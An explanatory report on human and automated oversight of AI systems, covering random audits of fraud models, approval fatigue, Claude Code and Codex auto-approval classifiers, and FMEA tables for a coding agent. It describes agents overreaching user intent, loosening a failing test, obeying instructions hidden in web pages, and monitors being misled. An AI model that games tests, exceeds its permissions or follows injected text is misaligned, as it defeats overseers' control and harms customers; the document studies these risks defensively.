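The remedy is a random audit, in which software picks a known share of automatic decisions at random and investigators find out whether they were correct. If 10 of 200 randomly chosen declined transactions turn out to be legitimate, the estimated error rate among declines is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 9%. The choice must be random because analysts who pick cases themselves will tend to pick suspicious ones. A bank can audit some groups more heavily if it weights the results by each group's chance of audit. An error found in a group with a 10% chance counts as 10 errors, and one found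 in a group with a 0.1% chance counts as 1,000.

An audit of automatically approved payments must be more thorough than an ordinary review because perhaps only 1 in 2,500 of these payments is fraudulent. An analyst who wrongly blocks 12% of honest payments would report hundreds of false frauds for each real one, so the auditor has to call the customer or wait for later reports.

Audits use staff time that automation is supposed to save, but too few audits can also increase the workload. Deng simulated audits on past online payments and allowed automatic approval only where the audits showed with high confidence that less than 2% of the approved payments were fraudulent.

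| Share of payments audited | Total share that people reviewed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At a 5% audit rate, evidence built up too slowly and more payments stayed with analysts. The results depend heavily on how stable fraud is. At a 10% audit rate, the system could automate 84% of payments if error rates stayed constant, but only 5% if they might rise by 0.05 percentage points a day. Deng also assumed that audit outcomes were known after three days, while a disputed card payment can take weeks.

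Audits can also uncover kinds of error that the model cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food assistance programme, compared reviewing only the cases an AI flagged with reviewing some unflagged cases as well. Even when the AI found every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors with the first approach and 27 with the second.

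Deng's results are the least favourable to automatic blocking. The system could block payments by itself only if audits showed that fewer than 5% of the blocked payments were legitimate. In two of the three sets of past transactions, the audits never showed this. A bank whose audits also fall short of this standard should send even its highest-scoring payments to analysts.

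## Where approval belongs in agentic coding

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions on a single task, most of them trivial. An organisation therefore has to choose where to require sign-off, meaning a recorded human approval before the work can go ahead.

### Five places for sign-off

| Place | What the approver sees | How often the agent asks | Whether harm can still be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
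| Plan | The intended steps in ordinary language | Once or twice per task | Nothing has happened yet |
| Each action | One command or file edit | Up to hundreds of times a day | Usually, if the action stays inside the sandbox |
| Sandbox boundary | A request to reach a file, network or system outside the sandbox | For a small share of actions | Often not, once the action has run |
| Pull request | The code difference, the description and the test results | Once per set of changes | Yes for the code, but not for anything the agent has already done elsewhere |
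| Release | The merged changes, the test results and the plan for reversing the release | Once per version | Engineers can restore the old program, but not lost data or money |

Suppose the agent fixing the double charges must also refund the customers. It plans to ignore repeat charges within 60 seconds and then run a refund script on the live payments database. An engineer who knows that the bank can take 90 seconds to reply can correct this plan in one sentence. The agent weakens the test only after its code fails, so a reviewer can see that change in the pull request but not in the plan. By then it is too late to check the refunds, so if the script would pay the wrong customers, someone has to stop it before it runs on the live database.

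Each place can catch a mistake that the others miss, but requiring approval at all five has a drawback, because people pay less attention the more often they have to approve something.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many routine actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

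What the approver sees probably explains part of the large difference between approval rates for commands and plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and previews of file changes give the approver the most information. Most prompts in commercial products concern single commands, which give the least, often just the raw command on one line. The 97% figure does not prove carelessness, though, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger.

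A short command can be as hard to judge as a long one. If it runs a script, the approval prompt shows the script's name but not what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with a few reports involving both.

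Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still often approve some types of action without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share was 36% for access to the internet and connected services, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

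Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. This is a reason to doubt that a training course on agent risks would make developers review actions more closely, though it does not show that awareness makes people careless. Developers who inspected code diffs approved several risky types of action less casually. All these answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

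### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic also tested approval directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

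| | Dangerous commands blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Classifier | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's blocking rate did not change with session length.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than the classifier alone. Having these testers approve every command after the automated check would have added very little protection, although it may feel safer.

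The experiment has several limits. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers let it work longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval had no consequences for them, and an engineer whose own database is at risk may be more careful. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking the same person as they tire. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

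Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade them for harm the user had not explicitly requested. Harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not show how common such harm is overall.

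### When people do better

A simple calculation shows why asking less often can be safer. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a session, of which four are dangerous and evenly spread. Suppose also that the approver catches 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% after that. The expected number she catches is

1 × 0.17 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.32

Now suppose a rule automatically allows 160 requests that look routine, including one of the four dangerous ones. She sees only 40 requests, three of them dangerous, and the expected number she catches is 3 × 0.17 = 0.51. She does better even though she never sees the fourth. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses modelling, not observations of people, to reach the same general conclusion that, past a certain point, sending more actions to a tiring approver makes the system less safe.

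Catching half a command out of four on average is still poor, but people can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

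The published figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, compared with about 54% for automated review and 40% for standing rules. People did at least about as well as the automated system, unlike in Anthropic's experiment. They had only 18 prompts, which described actions instead of showing raw commands, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers had a coding task to finish and saw one bad command among many good ones.

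The standing rules failed because they sent most decisions back to participants, who had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically. A rule such as "never delete anything without asking" therefore protects people only if they examine the request, so for the worst actions, a rule that forbids the action outright is safer.

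### Automated approval in Claude Code and Codex

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer automated approval, but they apply it at different points. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So does anything that a narrow rule of the user's allows.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because people can review and reverse them later.
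3. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could make a bad action sound reasonable. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way or ask. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

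In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook a vague request for consent. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a pull request does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate.

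Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers use.

OpenAI places the check at the sandbox boundary. Codex works freely inside the sandbox, and a separate agent decides each request to go beyond it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use:

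| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no approval | 9,280 |
| Asked to cross the boundary | 720 |
| Approved automatically | 713 |
| Refused | 7 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

If a person took ten seconds to read each request, approving all 10,000 actions would take about 28 hours, and approving the 720 would take two. Under automated approval, the person answers only three questions. Each should get more attention than each of the 720 would, although OpenAI doesn't report how well people answer them.

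Trębacz and colleagues measured recall, the share of dangerous actions the system refused, mostly on artificial cases because real ones are rare. Recall was 90.3% for actions in which an overeager agent moved data, weakened security or did something irreversible. It was 99.3% for attempts to misuse the agent through instructions hidden in material it reads, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. On a harder monitoring benchmark, the system refused at least one action in 96.1% of the runs it should have stopped.

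The company warns that automated approval does not guarantee security, and that its own testers misled the system into approving some commands. The system is not meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, and it does not check actions inside the sandbox. The 9,280 unchecked actions are therefore safe only if the sandbox contains nothing important. OpenAI's *Auto-review* page advises organisations with too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a narrow rule that allows one test command. Broad rules can remove the protection.

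If all seven refused actions deserved refusal, then at the rates in Anthropic's experiment a person would catch about one (7 × 0.136) and the classifier about six (7 × 0.89). Late in a long session, the person would probably catch none. The comparison is rough because the seven actions come from Codex, while the rates come from Claude Code tests with different commands, and because some of the seven may have been harmless.

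Even on these favourable figures, the classifier has only a 44% chance (0.89⁷) of catching all seven if its mistakes are independent. An organisation that cannot risk losing its customer database should therefore keep the credentials for deleting it out of the agent's reach, rather than rely on approval by a person or a classifier.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

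Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users also have more to interrupt when the agent has approval for everything, and the data do not show whether the interruptions came in time. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching works well enough when the agent misunderstands a task, but not when it runs a database command that finishes in half a second.

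Such commands seem to be rare. In a sample of almost a million agent actions from Anthropic's business customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). A model classified the actions, often without information about the wider system, so the true share could be different. If the estimate is roughly right, about 80 of every 10,000 actions would need an approver's full attention.

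Developers want agents to check with them at similar points. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to ask before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when instructions were ambiguous. Only 20% kept or audited logs of the agent's actions, which would make it hard for many to find out later what an agent had done between approvals.

### Who reviews the pull request

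Review of a pull request covers many actions at once and shows their combined effect on the code. Studies disagree on how often it happens. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites work by Duma and colleagues, who found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human pull requests. It calculated a rate for each project before combining the rates, so a few huge projects could not dominate the result.

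Evidence on how thorough the reviews are is also mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests drew slightly more discussion, but their median time to merge was longer. Neither speed nor the number of comments shows whether reviewers found the important faults. More encouragingly, *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study in which projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but a person had to revise nearly half of those first.

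Developers may no longer be able to read all the code closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. Automated review can take over some of this work. Trębacz and colleagues reported in their earlier work on verifying code that OpenAI's review system commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human pull requests.

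The system deliberately leaves out some possible bugs. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment only when its expected value is positive:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking it takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 60% chance of being correct is worth 36 − 5 − 4 = 27 minutes on average, while one with a 10% chance is worth 6 − 5 − 9 = −8. Leaving out the second comment is sensible for everyday code because people ignore a tool that keeps raising false alarms. In a payment system, catching a bug might save 100 hours instead of one, and then even the 10% warning is well worth posting. An organisation should therefore make automated review more sensitive for critical code.

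The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the code at OpenAI, so it might miss its own mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues found the review similarly effective on human and Codex code, but with less computing time its performance fell faster on model-written code. A person who knows what the software is for is still the best protection against a change that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

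### Amazon's outages

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports conflicting accounts of the cause. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

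Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company added that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

The two sides also disagree about what changed afterwards. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026). Roytburg describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, with two reviews and written documentation required before any deployment.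 The last two reports may be compatible with Amazon's denial, since extra review for critical systems is different from a special rule for engineers who use AI.

Amazon does confirm that it added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, after an earlier incident. In December 2025, a tool that helps customers track their cloud spending failed in one region. The Financial Times blamed AI, while Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions.

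If Amazon's account is right, sign-off on AI-written code would have prevented neither incident. In one, a person acted on bad advice, and in the other, someone had too much access. An approval rule based on what a change can affect would have covered both. It is also easier to enforce than a rule for "AI-assisted" work, which relies on engineers declaring when they used AI.

### What a good request looks like

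Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) recommends stricter approval requirements as an action becomes harder to reverse and affects more people or systems. Before asking for approval, software should split a compound action into its parts and describe each part from the tool call itself rather than from the agent's description. Fixed rules should determine when approval is necessary, and the organisation should monitor how often requests appear.

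In the refund task, the agent might ask to "finish the double-charge fix and reconcile affected accounts". This routine-sounding request combines a code change, a database query and a payment run. Following Microsoft's advice, the software would ask about the payment run separately: "Send 1,312 refunds totalling €48,900 from the live account. This cannot be reversed." An approver who expected about 200 refunds would stop at once.

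For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Their decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it suited the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. The team recommends that tools show clearly whether an action can be reversed and let people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. For example, an engineer who refuses the payment run may want a corrected list of customers, or may not want the agent to send refunds at all.

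Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. A tool that stops requesting approval after 20 quick approvals could remove the check just when the approver has stopped reading.

How well approval works depends on the approvers as well as the design, so before deployment a reviewer should plant some harmless requests that look dangerous, including some late in long sessions. If approvers let most of them through, the organisation should cut the number of approval requests or block the kinds of action they let through. The following assignments are a reasonable starting point.

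| Type of action | Sign-off |
|---|---|
| Reading project files, editing code or running tests inside the sandbox | None at the time, but the system logs the action and the pull request shows the edits |
| Downloading a package that the organisation has already approved | None, under a narrow standing rule |
| Using a new package or contacting an unfamiliar website | Automated check, with an approver for anything it refuses |
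| Starting a large or ambiguous task | Approver agrees the plan |
| Reading passwords, keys or personal data | Approver, for a stated purpose and a limited time |
| Merging ordinary code | One person other than whoever instructed the agent, after independent tests |
| Merging code for payments, benefits or security | Two people, including one who knows the system well |
| Changing live data, or sending money or messages to customers | Approver for each batch, after seeing its exact size and effect, with a second person above a set limit |
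| Releasing a new version | Named engineer, with a tested way to restore the previous version |
| Deleting backups, or changing the agent's own permissions or logs | Not available to the agent; an authorised person does it separately |

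## Listing failure modes step by step with FMEA

Sign-off rules protect only against dangers that someone has identified, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a systematic way to identify them. A team goes through a process one step at a time, lists the ways each step could fail, and decides which failures to deal with first. Aerospace and defence engineers developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s, and carmakers now expect it of their suppliers. The international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers software and human actions as well as hardware, so one analysis can include a bank's fraud model, data and analysts.

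### Cause, failure mode, effect and hazard

Suppose the feed supplying a fraud model with recent account activity stops updating overnight. The model keeps scoring payments using old data, and the bank approves fraudulent payments it would normally have caught.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The circumstances that lead to a failure | The data feed stops updating |
| Failure mode | The manner in which a step fails | The scores rest on old data |
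| Effect | The consequence of the failure, inside or outside the step that failed | The bank approves frauds, and customers lose money |
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm | The bank is releasing payments without a reliable fraud check |

"Cause" and "effect" here follow the entries *failure cause* (2024) and *failure effect* (2015) in Electropedia, an online dictionary of engineering terms. Electropedia defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs" and a failure as a "loss of ability to perform as required" (*failure*, 2015), so reviewers need to know what a step is required to do before they can list its failure modes.

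The same event can have different labels in different parts of an analysis. The stalled feed is a cause when analysing the scoring step, but a failure mode when analysing the feed, where the cause might be an expired password. A hazard is a condition of the whole system, so a mistyped threshold could create the same hazard even if the feed was working.

Distinguishing the cause, the failure mode and the effect helps a team see how many remedies it has. The team can prevent the cause by renewing passwords automatically, catch the failure mode by checking the age of the data before each score, or limit the effect by holding large payments when the data are old.

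### The procedure

1. Draw the process as a series of steps, from the customer's instruction to the final decision.
2. State what each step must do. "Give the model account data no more than ten minutes old" is a better statement than "supply data", because anyone can tell when the step has failed.
3. Ask how the step could fail, using prompts such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too late".
4. Trace each failure mode forwards to its effects and backwards to its causes.
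5. List the checks that already exist. For the feed, the bank might have only a daily report.
6. Rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how likely the failure is. Detection works in reverse, with 10 for a failure that the existing checks would almost certainly miss.
7. Choose actions, and give each one an owner and a deadline.
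8. Rate the failure again once the actions are in place.

The traditional way to rank the failures is by risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

If the team rates the stalled feed 8 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 7 for detection, its RPN is 224. An alarm that sounds when the data are more than ten minutes old might lower the detection rating from 7 to 2 and the RPN to 64. Severity stays at 8 because an alarm does not make a missed fraud less harmful. Teams often have to guess the detection rating, but tests with planted errors can measure the catch rate instead, as a later section explains.

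*A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) advises teams to plan 10 to 15 hours of meetings for a first FMEA, even on a narrow topic.

### Why the risk priority number misleads

Suppose one failure would permanently delete customers' records and has ratings of 10, 2 and 5. Another would delay some refunds by a day and has ratings of 5, 4 and 5. Both have an RPN of 100, although the first is far more severe.

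The underlying problem is that the ratings are ranks rather than quantities. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning. For example, a failure rated 9, 2 and 5 has an RPN of 90, which puts it below the delayed refunds. If the scale's designers had labelled the top two severity levels 15 and 20 instead of 9 and 10, the order of the levels would be the same, but the failure's RPN would be 15 × 2 × 5 = 150. It would then rank above the delayed refunds, even though the team's opinion of both failures hadn't changed.

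Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe further oddities, drawing on earlier work by Bowles. RPNs run from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 of those values are possible. The same change in a rating can also change the RPN by very different amounts. Severity, occurrence and detection ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give an RPN of 192, as do ratings of 8, 3 and 8. One extra point of severity raises the RPN to 256 for the first, milder failure but only to 216 for the second.

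These problems can affect real decisions. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British centre. Coaching patients' breathing when they did not need it had the highest RPN, 400, with a severity of 5. Overriding a failed check on the radiation dose had a severity of 9 but ranked lower, with an RPN of 360.

The RPN's defenders could reply that it is only a rough way to start a discussion. Shebl and colleagues accept that scores can guide a team, but warn that people may try to lower the number instead of preventing the failure.

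### Action priority

In June 2019, American and German car-industry bodies replaced their separate FMEA manuals with a joint handbook, which AIAG (2019), the American body, called the first international guide to the method. The handbook replaces the RPN with an "action priority", as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. The team still rates severity, occurrence and detection, but looks up the combination in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, according to *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a manual from the software company Relyence. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, has also introduced action priority.

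Although both failures had an RPN of 100, the table gives deleted records (10, 2, 5) a medium priority and delayed refunds (5, 4, 5) a low one. A high priority means the team must either improve its controls or write down why the present ones are good enough. According to the handbook's list of corrections, AIAG and VDA's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック* (2020), the priority stays the same if nobody acts, so planning an improvement is not enough to lower it.

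Action priority avoids the problem with multiplying ratings, but the ratings are still subjective. It also leaves ties, since both radiotherapy failures would be high. Someone also has to decide which combinations count as high. *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy* adapted the table for cancer treatment so that 395 of the 1,000 possible combinations were high or very high, about 24% more than before. A benefits agency could reasonably be stricter than a carmaker too, but it should set its table before it sees which of its failures would need expensive work.

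### A version for machine learning

*Introducing the ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the process of building a machine-learning model rather than to the finished model. It divides this process into eleven steps and lists possible failures and remedies for each. Most of the researchers work at Torc Robotics, an autonomous-vehicle company.

| Step | Example of a failure |
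|---|---|
| 1. Request data | The request leaves out data that the model needs |
| 2. Collect data | Manually collected data do not match the request |
| 3. Ingest data | Delays leave the model with outdated information |
| 4. Validate data | Anomalies go unnoticed |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its training data too closely |
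| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant inputs remain |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single measure |
| 9. Deploy model | The team cannot go back to an earlier version |
| 10. Validate model | The test data are not independent |
| 11. Analyse feedback | Nobody notices that performance has drifted |

The list is a useful checklist because many faults in a model start long before training. But if deployment comes before validation, a bank should at first run the new model silently beside the old one, so that the new model cannot block anyone until the tests are complete.

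Some of the suggested remedies don't address their failures well. For example, the remedy for choosing an unsuitable algorithm is to tune its settings, which may still leave it unsuitable. Schmitt and colleagues also keep the RPN and acknowledge that the method still needs a proof of concept.

The eleven steps end with the model, so a fraud team has to add steps for analysts, customer letters and appeals. A coding agent's vendor has usually done the training, so the stages from instruction to release are a better starting point. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests looking more widely for causes, including changes in tools, unclear escalation paths, automation bias, deliberate attacks and weak control over changes.

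### An illustration for fraud detection

The table below gives an example for a bank whose model approves, blocks or refers payments. The ratings are invented and appear in the order severity, occurrence and detection. The priorities come from the car industry's priority table.

| Step and failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing check | Ratings | Priority | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
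| Labelling: recent frauds count as honest payments | Customers report fraud weeks later | The retrained model misses current frauds | Monthly recall report, which uses the same labels | 7, 8, 7 | High | Train only on payments old enough for most reports to have arrived |
| Scoring: a new kind of fraud gets low scores | Fraudsters change tactics | The bank approves many frauds | Weekly review of fraud losses | 8, 6, 5 | High | Audit a random sample of approved payments |
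| Scoring: honest customers from one ethnic group get high scores | Postcode stands in for ethnicity | The bank wrongly blocks that group more often | The model has no ethnicity input | 9, 4, 9 | High | Compare wrongful blocks between groups; retrain without postcode and compare |
| Review: analysts decide without reading the file | The queue grows faster than the team can work | Analysts release frauds and block honest customers | Average time per case | 7, 5, 6 | Medium | Adjust the review band to the staff available; plant test cases |
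| Data: long-standing accounts appear new | A move to a new system resets opening dates | The bank blocks loyal customers | Customer complaints | 8, 2, 8 | Medium | Compare dates in the old and new systems before the switch |

The ethnicity row has a poor detection rating because its existing check, removing ethnicity from the inputs, cannot show whether postcode has taken its place. A recall report is a similarly weak check for delayed labels if it treats unreported frauds as honest payments, because it will look best when the largest share of frauds is still unreported.

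Severity, like the price of a wrong block, depends on whose losses the team counts. A team that considered only the bank's losses could rate the wrong opening dates 3 instead of 8, which would lower the priority from medium to low. The team should write down whose harm each severity rating covers and include someone who deals with affected customers.

### An illustration for a coding agent

The next table, also an illustration with invented ratings, covers the agent that fixes the double charges and prepares the refunds.

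| Step and failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing check | Ratings | Priority | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call: the agent runs a trial refund on the live database | A settings file names the wrong environment | The company sends real money to the wrong people | The approver sees the command but not its target | 9, 3, 8 | High | Keep live credentials out of the sandbox; show the target in every request |
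| Access: the agent can delete backups | It inherits the engineer's permissions | One mistaken command makes a loss permanent | Yearly access review | 10, 2, 7 | High | Give the agent its own account with only the access it needs |
| Testing: the agent loosens a test | Its code cannot pass the original | Customers still pay twice | The approver reads the code difference | 7, 5, 6 | Medium | Run the original tests from a copy that the agent cannot edit |
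| Reading: the agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page | The model treats text it reads as a command | An outsider gets customer data | Automated check on requests to leave the sandbox | 9, 3, 5 | Medium | Block unapproved sites; keep customer data out of the sandbox |
| Tool call: the agent repeats a failing request thousands of times | Nobody has set a limit | The payment service slows down | Traffic alarm | 5, 5, 3 | Low | Limit requests and spending per task |

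The loosened test has a higher RPN (210) than the power to delete backups (140), but action priority reverses that order. This seems right, because engineers can repair bad code more easily than they can recreate lost records. Excess access is also a realistic worry, since Amazon blamed its December 2025 outage on a role with the wrong permissions.

Published lists of failure modes can suggest more rows, but teams should be wary of copying the ratings. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) classifies agent failures and gives illustrative severity ratings, which it describes as its authors' own judgments. Those ratings already account for how easily someone could detect the failure, so a team that put them into an FMEA and then rated detection separately would count detectability twice.

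Each row treats one failure by itself, but an agent acting in the wrong environment would do far more harm if it could also delete the backups. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that FMEA starts from individual components and functions rather than from the final disaster. Failures that arise from interactions therefore need the methods in the next section.

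Severity levels can also help to sort alerts once a system is running. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested this on 220 runs of an early-stage agent system that checked synthetic audit documents. Fixed rules sent 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 less serious ones to automatic tracking. This gave people far fewer findings to review, but sorting by severity works only on failures that the monitors detect. In this test, the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference.

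### Whether different teams find the same failures

In 2009, two teams from hospitals in the same English health trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They described the process in similar steps, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Together they found 83 different failures, so each team missed 33 of them, or about 40%. Their ratings also differed markedly, which gave the hospitals different priorities. The next section shows how the overlap can help estimate the number of failures both teams missed.

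Shebl and colleagues compared the two lists with 22 relevant incidents staff had reported over three years. Thirteen were of a kind the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, which neither list included. These proportions are rough because staff report only a small share of incidents. Still, people asked how a step could go wrong may forget that it might not happen at all. A fraud team could likewise list many kinds of wrong score and overlook payments that bypass the model.

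Ratings also vary widely between individuals. In the radiotherapy FMEA, team members differed by more than five points out of ten on at least one rating for half of the 34 failure modes originally listed. In *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Ashley and Armitage (2010) found that different ways of combining people's scores can produce different priorities. They suggest that teams agree on scores through discussion, because discussion brings out why members disagree.

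This evidence casts much more doubt on using FMEA to measure risk than on using it to find problems. If two competent teams rank the same process differently, a reviewer should not approve a system just because every RPN is below some limit. But the second hospital team found 33 failures that the first had missed, which is a good reason to use two teams. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) similarly recommends that several teams write safety requirements independently, and treats good agreement between them as an important sign of validity.

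Two full teams may cost too much for a small organisation. It could instead ask a few people, including at least one analyst or approver who does the work every day, to write separate lists of failure modes before the first meeting. Past incidents, complaints and successful appeals should also go on the list, since they do not depend on what people think of in a meeting.

### Drafting an FMEA with a language model

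Language models can suggest failures quickly, and in the best recent test they found some that experts had missed. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied software that plans cancer radiotherapy automatically. Experts had already analysed the software in two FMEAs, one of which listed 290 failure modes. Team members used four language models to look for more.

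| Result | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Suggested by the models | 190 |
| Vague, implausible or irrelevant | 44 |
| Duplicates | 67 |
| New and usable | 79 |

The three new failures the experts considered most serious all concerned human checks. Users might skip quality checks because they thought the software had done them, assume a colleague was responsible for them, or work in a clinic where nobody was assigned to check the outlines the software drew on scans. A bank or software company could easily have the same gaps between its model, its analysts and its approvers.

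The study had no group of experts who spent the same time looking for new failures without language models, so it does not show that the models are better than another round of human work. Radiotherapy staff at two South African centres found several suggested failures plausible but said their local safeguards made many of them unlikely.

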